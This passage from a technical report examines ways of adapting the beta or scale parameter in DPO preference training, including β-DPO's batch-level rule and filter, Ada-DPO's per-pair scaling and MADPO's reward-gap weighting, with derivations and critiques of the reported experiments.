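### Low-gap and high-gap data

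Wu and colleagues begin their case for varying beta with an experiment on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 conversations in which a person chose between two answers from an AI assistant. They call these pairs "low gap" because both answers come from the same source and tend to be similar. To make a "high gap" version, they kept each preferred answer and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. A third dataset mixed the two in equal parts.

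They then trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch at several values of beta. They measured how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answer above the one the annotator had preferred.

On the low-gap data, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, raising beta improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that closely matched pairs are informative and justify large updates, while a model trained on easily distinguished pairs overfits unless beta is high.

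Besides the size of the gap, the two datasets differ in where their answers come from. In the high-gap data, every rejected answer comes from Pythia and no preferred answer does, so any trace of Pythia's style always identifies the rejected answer. In the original data, both answers come from the same source, and similar pairs probably often have opposite labels. As shown earlier, the DPO loss can have a finite optimum when similar pairs have opposite labels, but not when the labels are perfectly consistent. A low beta might therefore let training go too far on the high-gap data even if the answers were equally good and differed only in style.

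The source of the rejected answers also matters because they are sampled from a model much like the ones being trained, so lowering their probability directly suppresses text the trained model would otherwise write. The original rejected answers come from a different assistant, so suppressing them may change the model's own output less.

A cleaner experiment would draw both answers from one model and vary only the gap in quality between them, measured by human grades like those for Llama 2 or by scores from a reward model. The existing experiment is good evidence that the best beta depends on the dataset, but weak evidence that beta should depend on how much better one answer is.

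### The rule and the moving threshold

Wu and colleagues measure the gap with DPO's implicit reward difference, computed at a fixed base value β₀, usually 0.1:

M = β₀h

The beta for a batch is then

β_batch = [1 + α(mean M − M₀)] β₀

where α sets how strongly beta reacts and M₀ is a threshold. Setting α to zero gives DPO. The threshold is a moving average of the batch means:

M₀ ← 0.9 M₀ + 0.1 × mean M

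DPO already computes every quantity in these formulas, so the adjustment costs almost nothing.

M is an implicit reward difference, so it is zero for every pair at the start of training, and the first step is ordinary DPO. A low M later doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are similar, for the reasons given earlier.

The moving average also removes most of the information in the overall level of M. If the mean of M rises steadily, M₀ trails it by the amount the mean rises in nine steps. With 64 pairs per batch, one pass over HH takes about 2,650 steps. If the mean rose evenly from 0 to 2 during that pass (an assumed figure), M₀ would trail by about 0.007, which would raise beta by 0.4% at α = 0.6. Beta therefore stays near β₀ on average and varies with how a batch compares with the last ten or so batches.

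### The filter

Before computing beta, Wu and colleagues randomly sample 80% of the pairs in each batch without replacement and discard the rest. Pairs with higher scores are more likely to be kept, where the score is a normal density centred on M₀ with a standard deviation estimated from the data. Wu and colleagues say in their slides that filtering makes training more stable, and that they do not offer this as a new filtering method.

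The filter is less likely to keep a pair the further its M is from M₀, with no sharp cut-off. If M follows a normal distribution, a pair exactly at M₀ stays in the batch about 94% of the time, compared with 81% at one standard deviation away, 31% at two, and 3% at three. At the first step, all pairs have the same M, so the filter selects pairs at random.

The filter removes equal numbers of pairs from both tails, but removing the lower tail affects training more. Suppose M has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A pair two standard deviations above the mean has an M of 5 and a gradient below 1% of the maximum, while a pair two below has an M of −3 and a gradient at 95% of the maximum. The filter therefore affects training mainly by removing pairs that the model ranks wrongly, the same pairs to which AMaPO gives its largest margins.

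Another experiment by Wu and colleagues also supports this. They sorted the pairs in each batch by gradient and compared dropping the 20% with the largest gradients, the 20% with the smallest, or 10% from each end. Dropping the largest worked best. They suggest that these pairs, which they describe as having the smallest gaps, are especially likely to have flipped labels. That fits poorly with the motivation for the method, which is that low-gap pairs are the informative ones and should get a lower beta and larger updates.

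### How far beta moves in a shuffled batch

A batch mean varies much less than individual pairs do. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs and each batch holds 64 randomly chosen pairs, the batch mean has a standard deviation of 2/√64, or 0.25. With α at 0.6, a typical batch changes beta by 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, so beta mostly stays between 0.085 and 0.115. The actual change would be slightly smaller, because M₀ shifts a little towards each new batch and the filter removes extreme pairs. It would grow in proportion to the standard deviation of M.

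In shuffled data, a pair's beta depends almost entirely on which other pairs happen to share its batch. A pair whose M is 4 above the threshold raises the batch's beta by less than 4%, although the same formula applied to that pair alone would raise beta by 240%.

Wu and colleagues raise beta on high-gap batches to make updates more cautious, but a larger beta shrinks the gradient only for well-separated pairs. The table shows the effect of raising beta from 0.1 to 0.115.

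| M of the pair | Gradient, beta 0.100 | Gradient, beta 0.115 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.073 | 0.087 | +19% |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.058 | +15% |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.028 | +3% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | −12% |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.0011 | −36% |

The higher beta reduces a pair's gradient once M passes roughly 1.2, but the pairs below that point supply most of the batch's gradient. In a batch where M averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the higher beta increases the sum of the gradients by about 12%. β-DPO therefore makes a somewhat larger update on a high-gap batch, unless training has pushed most pairs well past M = 1.

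### Negative betas for single pairs

Wu and colleagues first considered giving each pair its own beta:

βᵢ = [1 + α(Mᵢ − M₀)] β₀

This version responds to each pair, but the formula can go below zero. Take α = 0.6, M₀ = 1 and β₀ = 0.1 as assumed values. A pair with M = −1 gets

β = [1 + 0.6 × (−1 − 1)] × 0.1 = −0.02

If the optimiser treats beta as a constant at each step, a negative beta makes the loss −log σ(βh) fall as h falls, so training makes the rejected response more likely relative to the preferred one. This reversed gradient has a size of 0.009, compared with 0.073 in the right direction under DPO, so one such step does limited damage. But lowering h also lowers M, which makes beta more negative the next time a similar pair appears.

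Beta becomes negative whenever M is more than 1/α below the threshold, which here means below −0.67. If M is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, about a fifth of the pairs fall in that range. Some of these pairs may have wrong labels, and reversing those would help, but the formula treats them the same as correctly labeled pairs that the model has failed to learn.

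Where beta stays positive, the pair-level rule widens the separation for weak preferences and narrows it for strong ones. If annotators split 62 to 38 on one pair and 95 to 5 on another, the corresponding reward differences are 0.5 and 3. With beta fixed at 0.1, the optimal values of h are 5 and 30. Under the pair-level rule with the same α and M₀, setting M[1 + α(M − M₀)] equal to each reward difference gives 6.4 and 19.3 instead. An offset that grows with preference strength, as in ODPO, has the opposite effect.

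Developers can avoid negative values by setting a floor on beta, but neither the published formulas nor the algorithm listing includes one. The public code's instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *info-fusion-dpo* entry for a third party's copy, list only two settings to choose, the filtering ratio (0.2 in the example) and α (0.6). The training code could still contain a floor, so a developer would need to check it before using the pair-level rule.

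One ablation suggests that some safeguard kept beta from going negative. Wu and colleagues replaced the moving average with constant thresholds from 0 to 10. With α at 0.6 and M at zero, any threshold above 1.67 makes beta negative from the first step, and a threshold of 10 makes it −0.5. A negative beta would train the model to prefer the rejected answers. Yet the run with a threshold of 10 had a win rate of 56.75%, compared with 57.07% for the moving average. Either the code kept beta positive or the run used an α below 0.1. If a floor held beta at a small constant for much of that run, the similar win rates would imply that adapting beta to each batch adds very little.

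The other constant thresholds gave about 53% at 0, 54% at 1 and 3, 56% at 5 and 53% at 7. If the threshold had a smooth effect, the results probably wouldn't zigzag like this, so differences of two or three points between runs may be noise.

### Batch-level against pair-level adjustment

To compare the two versions, Wu and colleagues mixed high-gap and low-gap data in different proportions.

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | Pair-level beta | Batch-level beta |
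|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 20% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

With 30% high-gap pairs, the batch-level version scored 51.3% and DPO scored 48.0%. The pair-level version was slightly worse than DPO at the two lower shares of high-gap pairs and much worse at 40%. It also widened the distribution of reward differences by the end of training, as self-reinforcing betas would. Wu and colleagues attribute the pair-level version's failure to outliers that receive extreme betas, which distort the updates.

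These results are a good reason not to apply the linear formula to single pairs. They are weaker evidence against pair-level adjustment in general, because Wu and colleagues did not test a version that kept beta within fixed positive limits. For example, a rule that could only halve or double beta would never reverse a label.

The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues describe the two variants as forms of the complete β-DPO algorithm, which includes the filter, so some of the batch-level version's lead over DPO may come from discarding pairs. The lead also seems too large to be explained by betas that move by 15%. DPO apparently used the default beta of 0.1, although the motivating experiment had shown that a higher value works better on high-gap data. A fixed beta tuned for each mixture might have narrowed the gap, particularly at 40%, where DPO's win rate fell sharply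 and the batch-level version recovered only about six of the lost points.

### Separating beta from the filter

On the original HH data, Wu and colleagues tested the two components separately.

| Model | DPO | Dynamic beta only | Dynamic beta and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 26.19% | 27.15% | 30.18% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.78% | 43.51% | 48.67% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.51% | 55.19% | 57.07% |

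Filtering with a fixed beta of 0.1 raised the win rate by 2.8 points to 29.03% on the smallest model and by 1.9 points to 53.42% on the largest. Dynamic beta alone added 1.0 point on the smallest model, less than a point on the middle one, and 3.7 points on the largest. Using both on the largest model added 5.6 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate gains.

Most of the total gain on the two smaller models therefore depends on the filter. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models can benefit from a better beta, while smaller ones depend more on filtering. Three models are too few to establish this trend, and the result for dynamic beta on the largest model is uncertain. If GPT-4 judged 500 responses per model, each win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and a gain of 3.7 points would be only slightly more than one standard error of the difference between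 two independent samples.

Wu and colleagues tested α from 0.2 to 2 and report that a dynamic beta outperformed a fixed one over a wide range of settings, usually performing best with α between 0.6 and 1. Discarding 30% of pairs worked best for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and discarding 50% worked best for the smallest. Adding the method to IPO, KTO (which learns from separate judgements of good and bad responses) and SPPO (a self-play method) also raised win rates. The relative increase for IPO was 17.9%.

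The sampling temperature made a larger difference than any of these. As it rose from 0 to 1, DPO's win rate fell to 25%, while β-DPO's was still 54%. On summaries of Reddit posts, β-DPO was the only method whose win rate stayed above 50% at different temperatures. Filtering contributed most of the gain on that task, which Wu and colleagues attribute to noisier data. Small changes in beta from batch to batch are unlikely to explain the 29-point difference at temperature 1, so the filter may also keep the model's output usable at high temperatures.

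### AlpacaEval 2 and external rewards

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-Instruct (8B) and in some runs replaced M with the score difference from an external reward model, either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM. With external scores, M differs between pairs from the first step, and each pair's M stays fixed as the model learns. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with raw win rates in brackets.

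| Loss and source of M | Fixed beta | Batch-level beta | Pair-level beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, implicit reward | 40.4% (37.4%) | 43.4% (38.2%) | – |
| SimPO, implicit reward | 44.4% (39.0%) | 46.0% (40.2%) | – |
| SimPO, PairRM | 44.7% (39.0%) | 45.7% (39.8%) | 43.8% (38.5%) |
| SimPO, ArmoRM | 53.7% (47.5%) | 54.9% (49.7%) | 49.1% (45.5%) |

The batch-level version improves all eight numbers, but most gains are between 0.8 and 1.7 points, about the size of the noise that Meng and colleagues reported for a single raw win rate. The 2.9-point gain for DPO is only 0.8 points on the raw measure. On a Mistral 7B model, the raw win rate fell from 21.6% with DPO to 20.4% with β-DPO, a drop about as large as most of the gains. These results are consistent with a small benefit on Llama 3 but don't show that other models benefit.

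The pair-level runs are more informative because external scores rule out feedback between beta and the model's own mistakes. The version with ArmoRM still lost 4.7 points. ArmoRM had ranked the responses, so every preferred response had the higher score. Beta could therefore be negative only if the threshold exceeded a pair's score gap by more than 1/α.

SimPO's target of γ/β per token may explain the loss, because halving beta for a near-tie doubles that pair's target. The pair-level rule so sets the highest targets for the pairs whose scores differ least. A floor on beta would prevent reversed labels but would not fix this problem.

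### Rho's objections

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects that β-DPO gives a batch containing both easy and hard pairs one compromise beta, that its linear rule can make beta negative, and that its filter throws away useful pairs. Rho proposes MADPO, which weights each pair's loss using a separate reward model.

The formulas support the complaint about mixed batches, since a pair contributes only one sixty-fourth of the mean that sets its beta. Random shuffling makes nearly every batch mixed. Lee, Han and colleagues likewise state in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that no earlier method with a changing KL penalty can set a different penalty for each pair. Wu and colleagues accepted the compromise because, in their ablations, their pair-level rule did worse than a fixed beta in every comparison above. Grouping pairs with similar gaps into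 the same batch would let the batch-level rule respond to the gap without a separate beta for each pair, but it would also make beta vary more from batch to batch.

Instability is a serious problem for the pair-level formula but unlikely with the batch-level version. With α = 0.6, the batch mean would have to fall 1.67 below M₀ for beta to reach zero. Under the earlier assumptions, that is more than six standard deviations, which would not happen in a normal run on shuffled data. The risk grows when the mean is taken over fewer pairs. The public code's example splits batches of 64 across four processors and two accumulation steps, so each processor handles eight pairs at a time. If beta were computed from those eight pairs alone, it would typically move by about 42%, and it would be negative for roughly one group in a hundred.

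Rho's restatement of the rule exaggerates the danger because it averages h without multiplying by β₀. At β₀ = 0.1, the same α therefore produces swings ten times as large. A standard deviation of 2 in M corresponds to 20 in h and to 2.5 in the mean of h over a 64-pair batch. With α at 0.6, about a quarter of batches would then have a negative beta. A much smaller α would correct for the change of scale, so comparisons between the two versions depend on how wide a range of α a developer searches.

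The filter discards data, as Rho says. In a single epoch each pair comes up once, so a discarded pair is never used, and on HH this affects more than 30,000 pairs. Even so, filtering alone improved the win rate on both the smallest and the largest Pythia model. Discarding pairs with a very high M loses little training signal, because their gradients are close to zero. Discarding pairs with a very low M is riskier, because it removes the model's worst ranking mistakes along with the annotators' errors. HH is a noisy dataset, which favours filtering, but on carefully checked labels the same filter could remove the examples the model still has most to learn from.

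## Learning a scale for each pair: adaptive preference scaling

β-DPO's rule for single pairs set each beta with a fixed linear formula, and it did worse than a constant beta. Another option is to make the scale a variable in the loss and find its best value for each pair during training. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, took this approach. Their method learns a scaling factor, τ, for every pair. They want τ to be large when a preference is clear, so that the model learns a large reward difference, and small when it is ambiguous.

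Their complaint about the Bradley–Terry model is that it makes the log-odds of a preference proportional to the reward difference, with the same constant for every pair. They designed the method for reward models and then adapted it to DPO under the name Ada-DPO. (*AdaDPO* (2026), without the hyphen, is a different method, which rescales beta using a ratio capped at 2.)

### From a worst case to a loss

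Adaptive preference scaling takes its mathematics from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model against the least favourable weighting of the data within a set limit. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) developed algorithms for the version that uses KL divergence to set the limit. Hong and colleagues apply a separate limit to each pair instead of one limit to the whole dataset, and they aim to improve reward learning rather than robustness to shifted data.

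Let Δ be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is the largest value of

−pΔ − τ₀ · KL

over all weights p between 0 and 1 for which KL is at most ρ₀. Here p is the weight on the pair's own loss, −Δ, and the remaining 1 − p goes to a loss of zero. KL is the divergence of this split from an even one. It equals log 2 minus the entropy of p, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures uncertainty and peaks at log 2, or 0.69, when p is one half. With τ₀ at 1 and no limit on KL, the result is the ordinary logistic loss, apart from a constant.

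A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price, λ, for exceeding it. Writing τ for τ₀ + λ, the worst-case weight is p = σ(−Δ/τ), and substituting it gives

loss = −τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ, with ρ = ρ₀ − log 2

which training minimises over τ as well as over the rewards. Since λ cannot be negative, τ cannot fall below τ₀. Hong and colleagues add an upper bound, τ_max, because τ could otherwise grow without limit on clear preferences. The term ρτ matters only when ρ lies between −0.69 and 0. If ρ were positive, the best τ would always be τ₀.

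### Finding τ during training

At each training step, the algorithm holds the rewards fixed, finds τ for each pair in the batch, and then updates the model with those values. It starts from τ = 1 and takes a few Newton steps, which divide the slope of the loss by its curvature:

τ ← τ − [entropy(σ(Δ/τ)) + ρ] / [Δ² σ(Δ/τ) σ(−Δ/τ) / τ³]

After each step, the algorithm moves any τ outside the bounds to the nearer bound. Hong and colleagues used three steps for their robot experiments and five for language models. The extra computation is negligible compared with running the model.

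*To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) lists three drawbacks of optimising a separate temperature for each training example: the overhead of maintaining the temperatures, overfitting, and the lack of a temperature for new data. The first and third matter little here, because the algorithm recomputes τ from scratch each time it processes a pair and τ isn't used after training.

Hong and colleagues argue that the result must be close to the best τ because the loss is convex in τ. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, since full Newton steps can overshoot. One of their selected configurations uses ρ₀ = 0.5, bounds of 0.1 and 3 on τ, and three steps. For a pair with Δ = 1, the published update moves τ from 1 to 0.1, then to 3, then back to 0.1, although the best value is 0.34. The pair then gets a gradient near zero instead of about 0.05. The steps converge with the settings selected for summarisation,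 so the flaw affects only some configurations, and smaller steps would easily fix it.

### Ada-DPO and the inverse of beta

For DPO, the implicit reward difference βh takes the place of Δ. Beta can then be absorbed into τ, which leaves

loss = −τ log σ(h/τ) + ρτ

Adaptive preference scaling divides h by τ where DPO multiplies it by β, so τ acts as the inverse of β. A τ of 4 corresponds to a β of 0.25, and a τ of 0.1 to a β of 10. The method is meant to give clear preferences a large τ, and therefore a small β, whereas β-DPO raises β for them.

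In DPO, beta multiplies the gradient. Here, the factor τ in front of the loss cancels that multiplier, leaving a gradient of σ(−h/τ). Every pair therefore starts with a gradient of 0.5 whatever its τ, and a larger τ only makes the gradient fade later. This lets τ control how far a pair should separate without changing its starting gradient, as beta does.

### What the theory predicts for a divided vote

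Hong and colleagues justify the loss with a result about a single pair on which people disagree. Let a share p* of them prefer response A. Averaging the loss over both labels, the best reward difference for a given τ is τ times the log-odds of p*. Putting this back into the average loss leaves

[entropy(p*) + ρ] τ

which is a straight line in τ. The best τ is therefore always at one of its bounds: τ₀ if the entropy exceeds −ρ, and τ_max if it is smaller. With ρ at −0.4, the switch happens when p* passes about 86%. The table uses bounds of 0.1 and 5.

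| Share preferring A | Best τ | Best reward difference | Bradley–Terry reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| 87% | 5 | 9.5 | 1.90 |
| 95% | 5 | 14.7 | 2.94 |

Raising support from 85% to 87% multiplies the optimal reward difference by 55. Below this jump, the model should treat the responses as nearly equal, and above it the model should separate them about five times as far as Bradley–Terry would. This is closer to sorting pairs into two classes than to grading preference strength.

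Hong and colleagues note that p* is unknown in practice and that the result serves only as theoretical motivation.

### What happens with one label

Most pairs have one label, and Hong and colleagues don't analyse that case in the same detail. The derivation below is original to this report.

The slope of the loss with respect to τ is entropy(σ(Δ/τ)) + ρ. Setting it to zero gives the best τ between the bounds:

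entropy(σ(Δ/τ)) = −ρ

Only the ratio Δ/τ appears in this equation, so the solution fixes that ratio and τ must be proportional to |Δ|. At ρ = −0.4, the ratio is 1.84 in size, which makes τ equal to 0.54|Δ|. Substituting this into the loss gives two straight lines:

loss = −0.14Δ when the model ranks the pair correctly

loss = −0.86Δ when it ranks the pair wrongly

When τ is bounded between 0.1 and 5, these lines hold for |Δ| between 0.18 and 9.2. Outside that range, τ stays at one of its bounds, and the loss is curved like an ordinary logistic loss with a fixed scale.

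| Reward difference Δ | Best τ | Gradient, adaptive loss | Gradient, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4.35 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| 12 | 5.00 | 0.08 | 0.000006 |

Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a small amount, the gradient drops to 0.14 and stays there until the reward difference reaches 9.2. The logistic loss has a larger gradient up to a difference of 1.84 and a smaller one after that. A single label has no finite optimum, because the gradient shrinks beyond 9.2 but never reaches zero. *TPO* (2026), a later robust version of DPO, also starts from a worst case over each pair's label, but its loss includes a penalty that keeps the margin from growing without bound.

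The two lines also explain the jump in the previous table. Together they equal −Δ/2 + 0.36|Δ|. The second term is a penalty on the size of the reward difference, like the one in lasso regression, a method that sets weak effects to zero. When similar pairs have opposite labels, the first terms partly cancel but the penalties add up. The penalties keep the difference near zero unless more than 86% of the labels agree. The result for a divided vote still holds when τ is set separately for each label, because τ depends on |Δ| and so has the same value for both labels.

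### τ as a measure of preference strength

For a given ρ and pair of bounds, the best τ depends only on the current |Δ|, so it adds no information about preference strength beyond the reward difference. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 gets the same τ as one that it ranks correctly by 3, even if the first has a wrong label and the second is an obvious preference. Any estimate of strength has to come from how the model generalises between pairs, as it does under the logistic loss. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe this as generally true of RLHF without an explicit strength signal. Their method adds one, such as annotators' response times.

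Hong and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that τ follows preference strength. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, the average τ rose steadily with the true reward difference. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose with the dataset's confidence score for each comparison, which runs from 1 to 4. Both results would be expected if |Δ| tends to be larger for clearer preferences, which is probably also true of a model trained with the logistic loss. Plotting |βh| from plain DPO against the same confidence scores would show whether adaptive scaling adds anything.

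The relation between τ and confidence is also weak on summaries. The average τ stayed between roughly 3.0 and 3.6 across the four confidence levels, in a run where τ could range from 0.1 to 4. Even the least confident comparisons had an average τ much nearer the upper bound than the lower one.

About 40% of the τ values for summaries were at the upper bound, and the rest were spread over the range. On Ant, about 60% were at the upper bound, 10% at the lower bound and 30% in between. The single-label derivation predicts such a spread, whereas the result for a divided vote predicts values only at the two bounds. Ant is an especially clear test because the true reward determined every label, so differences in τ could not reflect disagreement among the labels. With the settings selected for summarisation, the derivation gives τ at the upper bound once |h| exceeds about 3.8. By this account, the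 40% are the pairs that training had separated that far, in either direction.

Two examples from the summarisation data fit the same explanation. In one, the rejected summary degenerates into repetitions of a single word. The pair's τ is 4.0, and Hong and colleagues report a learned reward difference of 30.4, compared with 1.13 under DPO. In the other, the two summaries are nearly identical. The pair's τ is 0.1, and the reward difference is 0.031, compared with 0.385 under DPO. The summaries share their first 23 words, which contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel in h, so |h| is likely to be small whatever annotators thought of the endings.

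The comparison with DPO may also mix units. If the DPO figures are βh with β = 0.1 and the Ada-DPO figures are h, DPO's h for the first pair would be 11.3, and the difference would be less than threefold. For the second pair, DPO's h would be 3.85, still far above Ada-DPO's value.

### Returns on simulated robots

The experiments on reward models used three tasks from the physics simulator PyBullet, in which a controller learns to move a robot. Hong and colleagues alternated between training the controller with PPO and training a small reward network on comparisons of the robot's recent behaviour, using either single steps or segments of 25 steps. They ran each method for 3 million time steps with 10 random seeds.

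They selected hyperparameters once by the controller's return (its total true reward) and once by the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences. The table gives the highest return under each criterion.

| Task and segment length | Logistic, selected by return | Adaptive, selected by return | Logistic, selected by accuracy | Adaptive, selected by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 1 step | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
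| Ant, 1 step | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper, 1 step | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | 2,576 | 2,690 | 2,564 | 2,609 |
| Ant, 25 steps | 2,833 | 2,960 | 2,738 | 2,917 |
| Hopper, 25 steps | 883 | 1,026 | 797 | 1,026 |

The returns are the strongest evidence for the method. The adaptive loss has the higher return in all twelve comparisons. With single steps and selection by return, the gains are 6% on HalfCheetah, 9% on Ant and 28% on Hopper. When Hong and colleagues sorted the returns of the 10 seeds, the adaptive loss was ahead at every percentile.

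Part of the adaptive loss's lead under the first criterion may come from a larger search. Its two extra settings meant that six times as many configurations were tried in the single-step search, and picking the highest return favours the method with more configurations. Extra configurations help less directly when selecting by accuracy, and the adaptive loss is still ahead there.

The selected settings also suggest a different source for the gains than the one Hong and colleagues emphasise. For single steps, both criteria selected a τ_max of 1 on Ant, as did the first criterion on Hopper. At τ = 1, the adaptive loss has the same gradient as the logistic loss. No pair in those runs could therefore get a larger scale than in the logistic loss, and the two losses differed only on pairs with small reward differences. On Ant with ρ₀ at 0.1, for example, the gradients are the same whenever |Δ|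 exceeds 0.94. Below that, the adaptive loss has a smaller gradient on correctly ranked pairs and a larger one on misranked pairs.

Hong and colleagues report that the adaptive loss learned larger reward differences than the logistic loss for strong preferences on Ant. A τ_max of 1 cannot produce this increase directly. The selected runs also differed in their training settings. Under the first criterion, the adaptive reward model trained for five epochs at each stage, while the logistic one trained for one epoch at five times the learning rate.

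### Summaries and dialogue

In their language experiments, Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH dialogues, and compared Ada-DPO with DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. On 800 test prompts, a model judge compared each answer with the starting model's answer, in both orders. An answer counted as a win only if it won both times. The preprint names Claude 2 as the judge, but the final version names Claude 3.

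Ada-DPO had the highest win rate of the four methods on both language tasks, with preference accuracy similar to the others. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than on the robot tasks because each language result comes from one seed, and a win rate near 50% on 800 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points. Hong and colleagues also selected each method's best model by win rate, the same measure used to rank the methods. For summaries, the listed search covers 64 configurations of Ada-DPO and 16 of DPO. If all configurations were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best of 64 instead of 16 would add about one point to the win rate by chance.

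### A quadratic penalty on τ

Hong and colleagues also propose a variant that needs no upper bound:

loss = −τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρ₀τ² − (log 2)τ

The squared term makes large values of τ increasingly costly. For a divided vote, the best τ is now

τ = [log 2 − entropy(p*)] / (2ρ₀)

or τ₀ if that is larger. With ρ₀ at 0.1, τ is 0.41 when 70% of people agree, 1.84 at 90% and 3.19 at 99%, and it can never exceed 3.47. The sudden switch is gone, and τ becomes a graded measure of agreement. With one label, though, τ still depends only on |Δ|, so the variant has no better source of information about preference strength.

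On Ant, the quadratic variant reached a return of 3,117, between the logistic loss (2,918) and the original adaptive loss (3,177). Its τ values were also more evenly spread. On the dialogue task, it won 56.0% of comparisons, compared with 53.4% for DPO. The 2.6-point gap is about one standard error of the difference between two independent samples. Both models ranked held-out dialogue pairs barely better than chance, with accuracies of 53.6% for the variant and 54.4% for DPO.

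### Selecting models by preference accuracy

Hong and colleagues also claim that under the adaptive loss, developers can tune reasonably well by selecting reward models on held-out preference accuracy alone. That accuracy is easy to measure, but the most accurate reward model often produces a poor policy. To avoid this, developers otherwise have to train a policy for every candidate or, for language models, pay for a judge.

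Accuracy is an incomplete guide to policy quality because it measures how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, but not how far apart it places them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning very slow if it gives similar rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A loss that changes the spacing of rewards could therefore improve the policy with little change in accuracy.

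This could explain the higher returns, but it doesn't imply that accuracy becomes a better guide. A direct test is to measure how much return drops when a developer selects on accuracy instead of return. In the single-step experiments, the drop on HalfCheetah was 104 with the logistic loss and 10 with the adaptive loss. It was 167 and 168 on Ant, and 580 and 557 on Hopper. With 25-step segments, the drop was smaller with the adaptive loss on Ant (43, down from 94) and Hopper (0, down from 87) but larger on HalfCheetah (81, up from 11). Across the six cases, the adaptive loss made the drop clearly smaller in three, left it about the same in two, and made it larger in one.

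The results support the practical advice better than the explanation. A developer who could measure only accuracy would have got a higher return with the adaptive loss on every robot task, because that loss produced higher returns to begin with. But on Hopper with single steps, the developer would have got only two-thirds of the return the adaptive loss could produce.

For language models, Hong and colleagues selected one DPO model and one Ada-DPO model per task by the accuracy of their implicit rewards. Ada-DPO had a substantially higher win rate on both tasks. Two comparisons with one seed each can show that the selected Ada-DPO models were better, but not that accuracy generally predicts the quality of a model's own answers better for Ada-DPO than for DPO.

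### Sensitivity to ρ

Hong and colleagues fixed τ₀ at 0.1 in all tasks and found that ρ matters more than the bounds. The value of ρ sets the level of agreement at which τ switches and, for pairs with one label, the two slopes of the loss.

| ρ₀ | ρ | Agreement needed for a large τ | Gradient, ranked correctly | Gradient, ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.64 | 66% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
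| 0.1 | −0.59 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | −0.39 | 87% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

They report that smaller values of ρ often work better. Their best language models used a ρ₀ of 0.1 for summaries and 0.05, the smallest value they tried, for dialogue. The choice seems to matter a good deal, since the win-rate axis in their plot of ρ's effect on summaries runs from 20% to 50%, a range far wider than the standard error of a single result.

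As ρ₀ approaches zero, the entropy of σ(Δ/τ) falls below −ρ for almost any reward difference, so nearly every pair gets τ_max. The loss then becomes DPO with a single beta of 1/τ_max, multiplied by a constant that Adam largely removes. The preference for a small ρ therefore moves the method from a scale for each pair towards one shared scale. For the selected language models, the matching betas are 0.25 for summaries and 0.2 for dialogue. The DPO baselines included a beta of 0.3 but neither of those values. Running DPO at 1/τ_max would separate the benefit of adapting τ from the benefit of a well-chosen constant.

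## Weights and temperatures set for each pair: MADPO and epsilon-DPO

Adaptive preference scaling sets each pair's scale from the reward difference already in the loss, so it has no separate measure of preference strength. Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO), which Rho released in October 2025 and later revised, weights each pair's loss by preference strength as measured by a separately trained reward model. ε-DPO changes beta slightly from pair to pair, based on a test of the model's own probabilities. AdaDPO, which is unrelated to Ada-DPO, gives the two responses in a pair different betas. MADPO, ε-DPO and AdaDPO all appeared after Wu and colleagues found that their linear rule for setting beta for each pair did worse than a constant beta.

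### From a reward gap to a weight

MADPO first trains a reward model on the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and then freezes it. Let g be the external reward gap, the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser. When g is negative, the reward model contradicts the label. A coefficient c depends on the size of the gap:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k·e^(λ(|g| − T))), with k = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min)

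For small gaps c is close to c_max, which must be above 1. It equals exactly 1 at the threshold T and falls towards c_min, which must be below 1, for large gaps. λ sets how abrupt the change is. (Rho writes τ for the threshold, which has nothing to do with the scaling factor above.) The weight on the pair is

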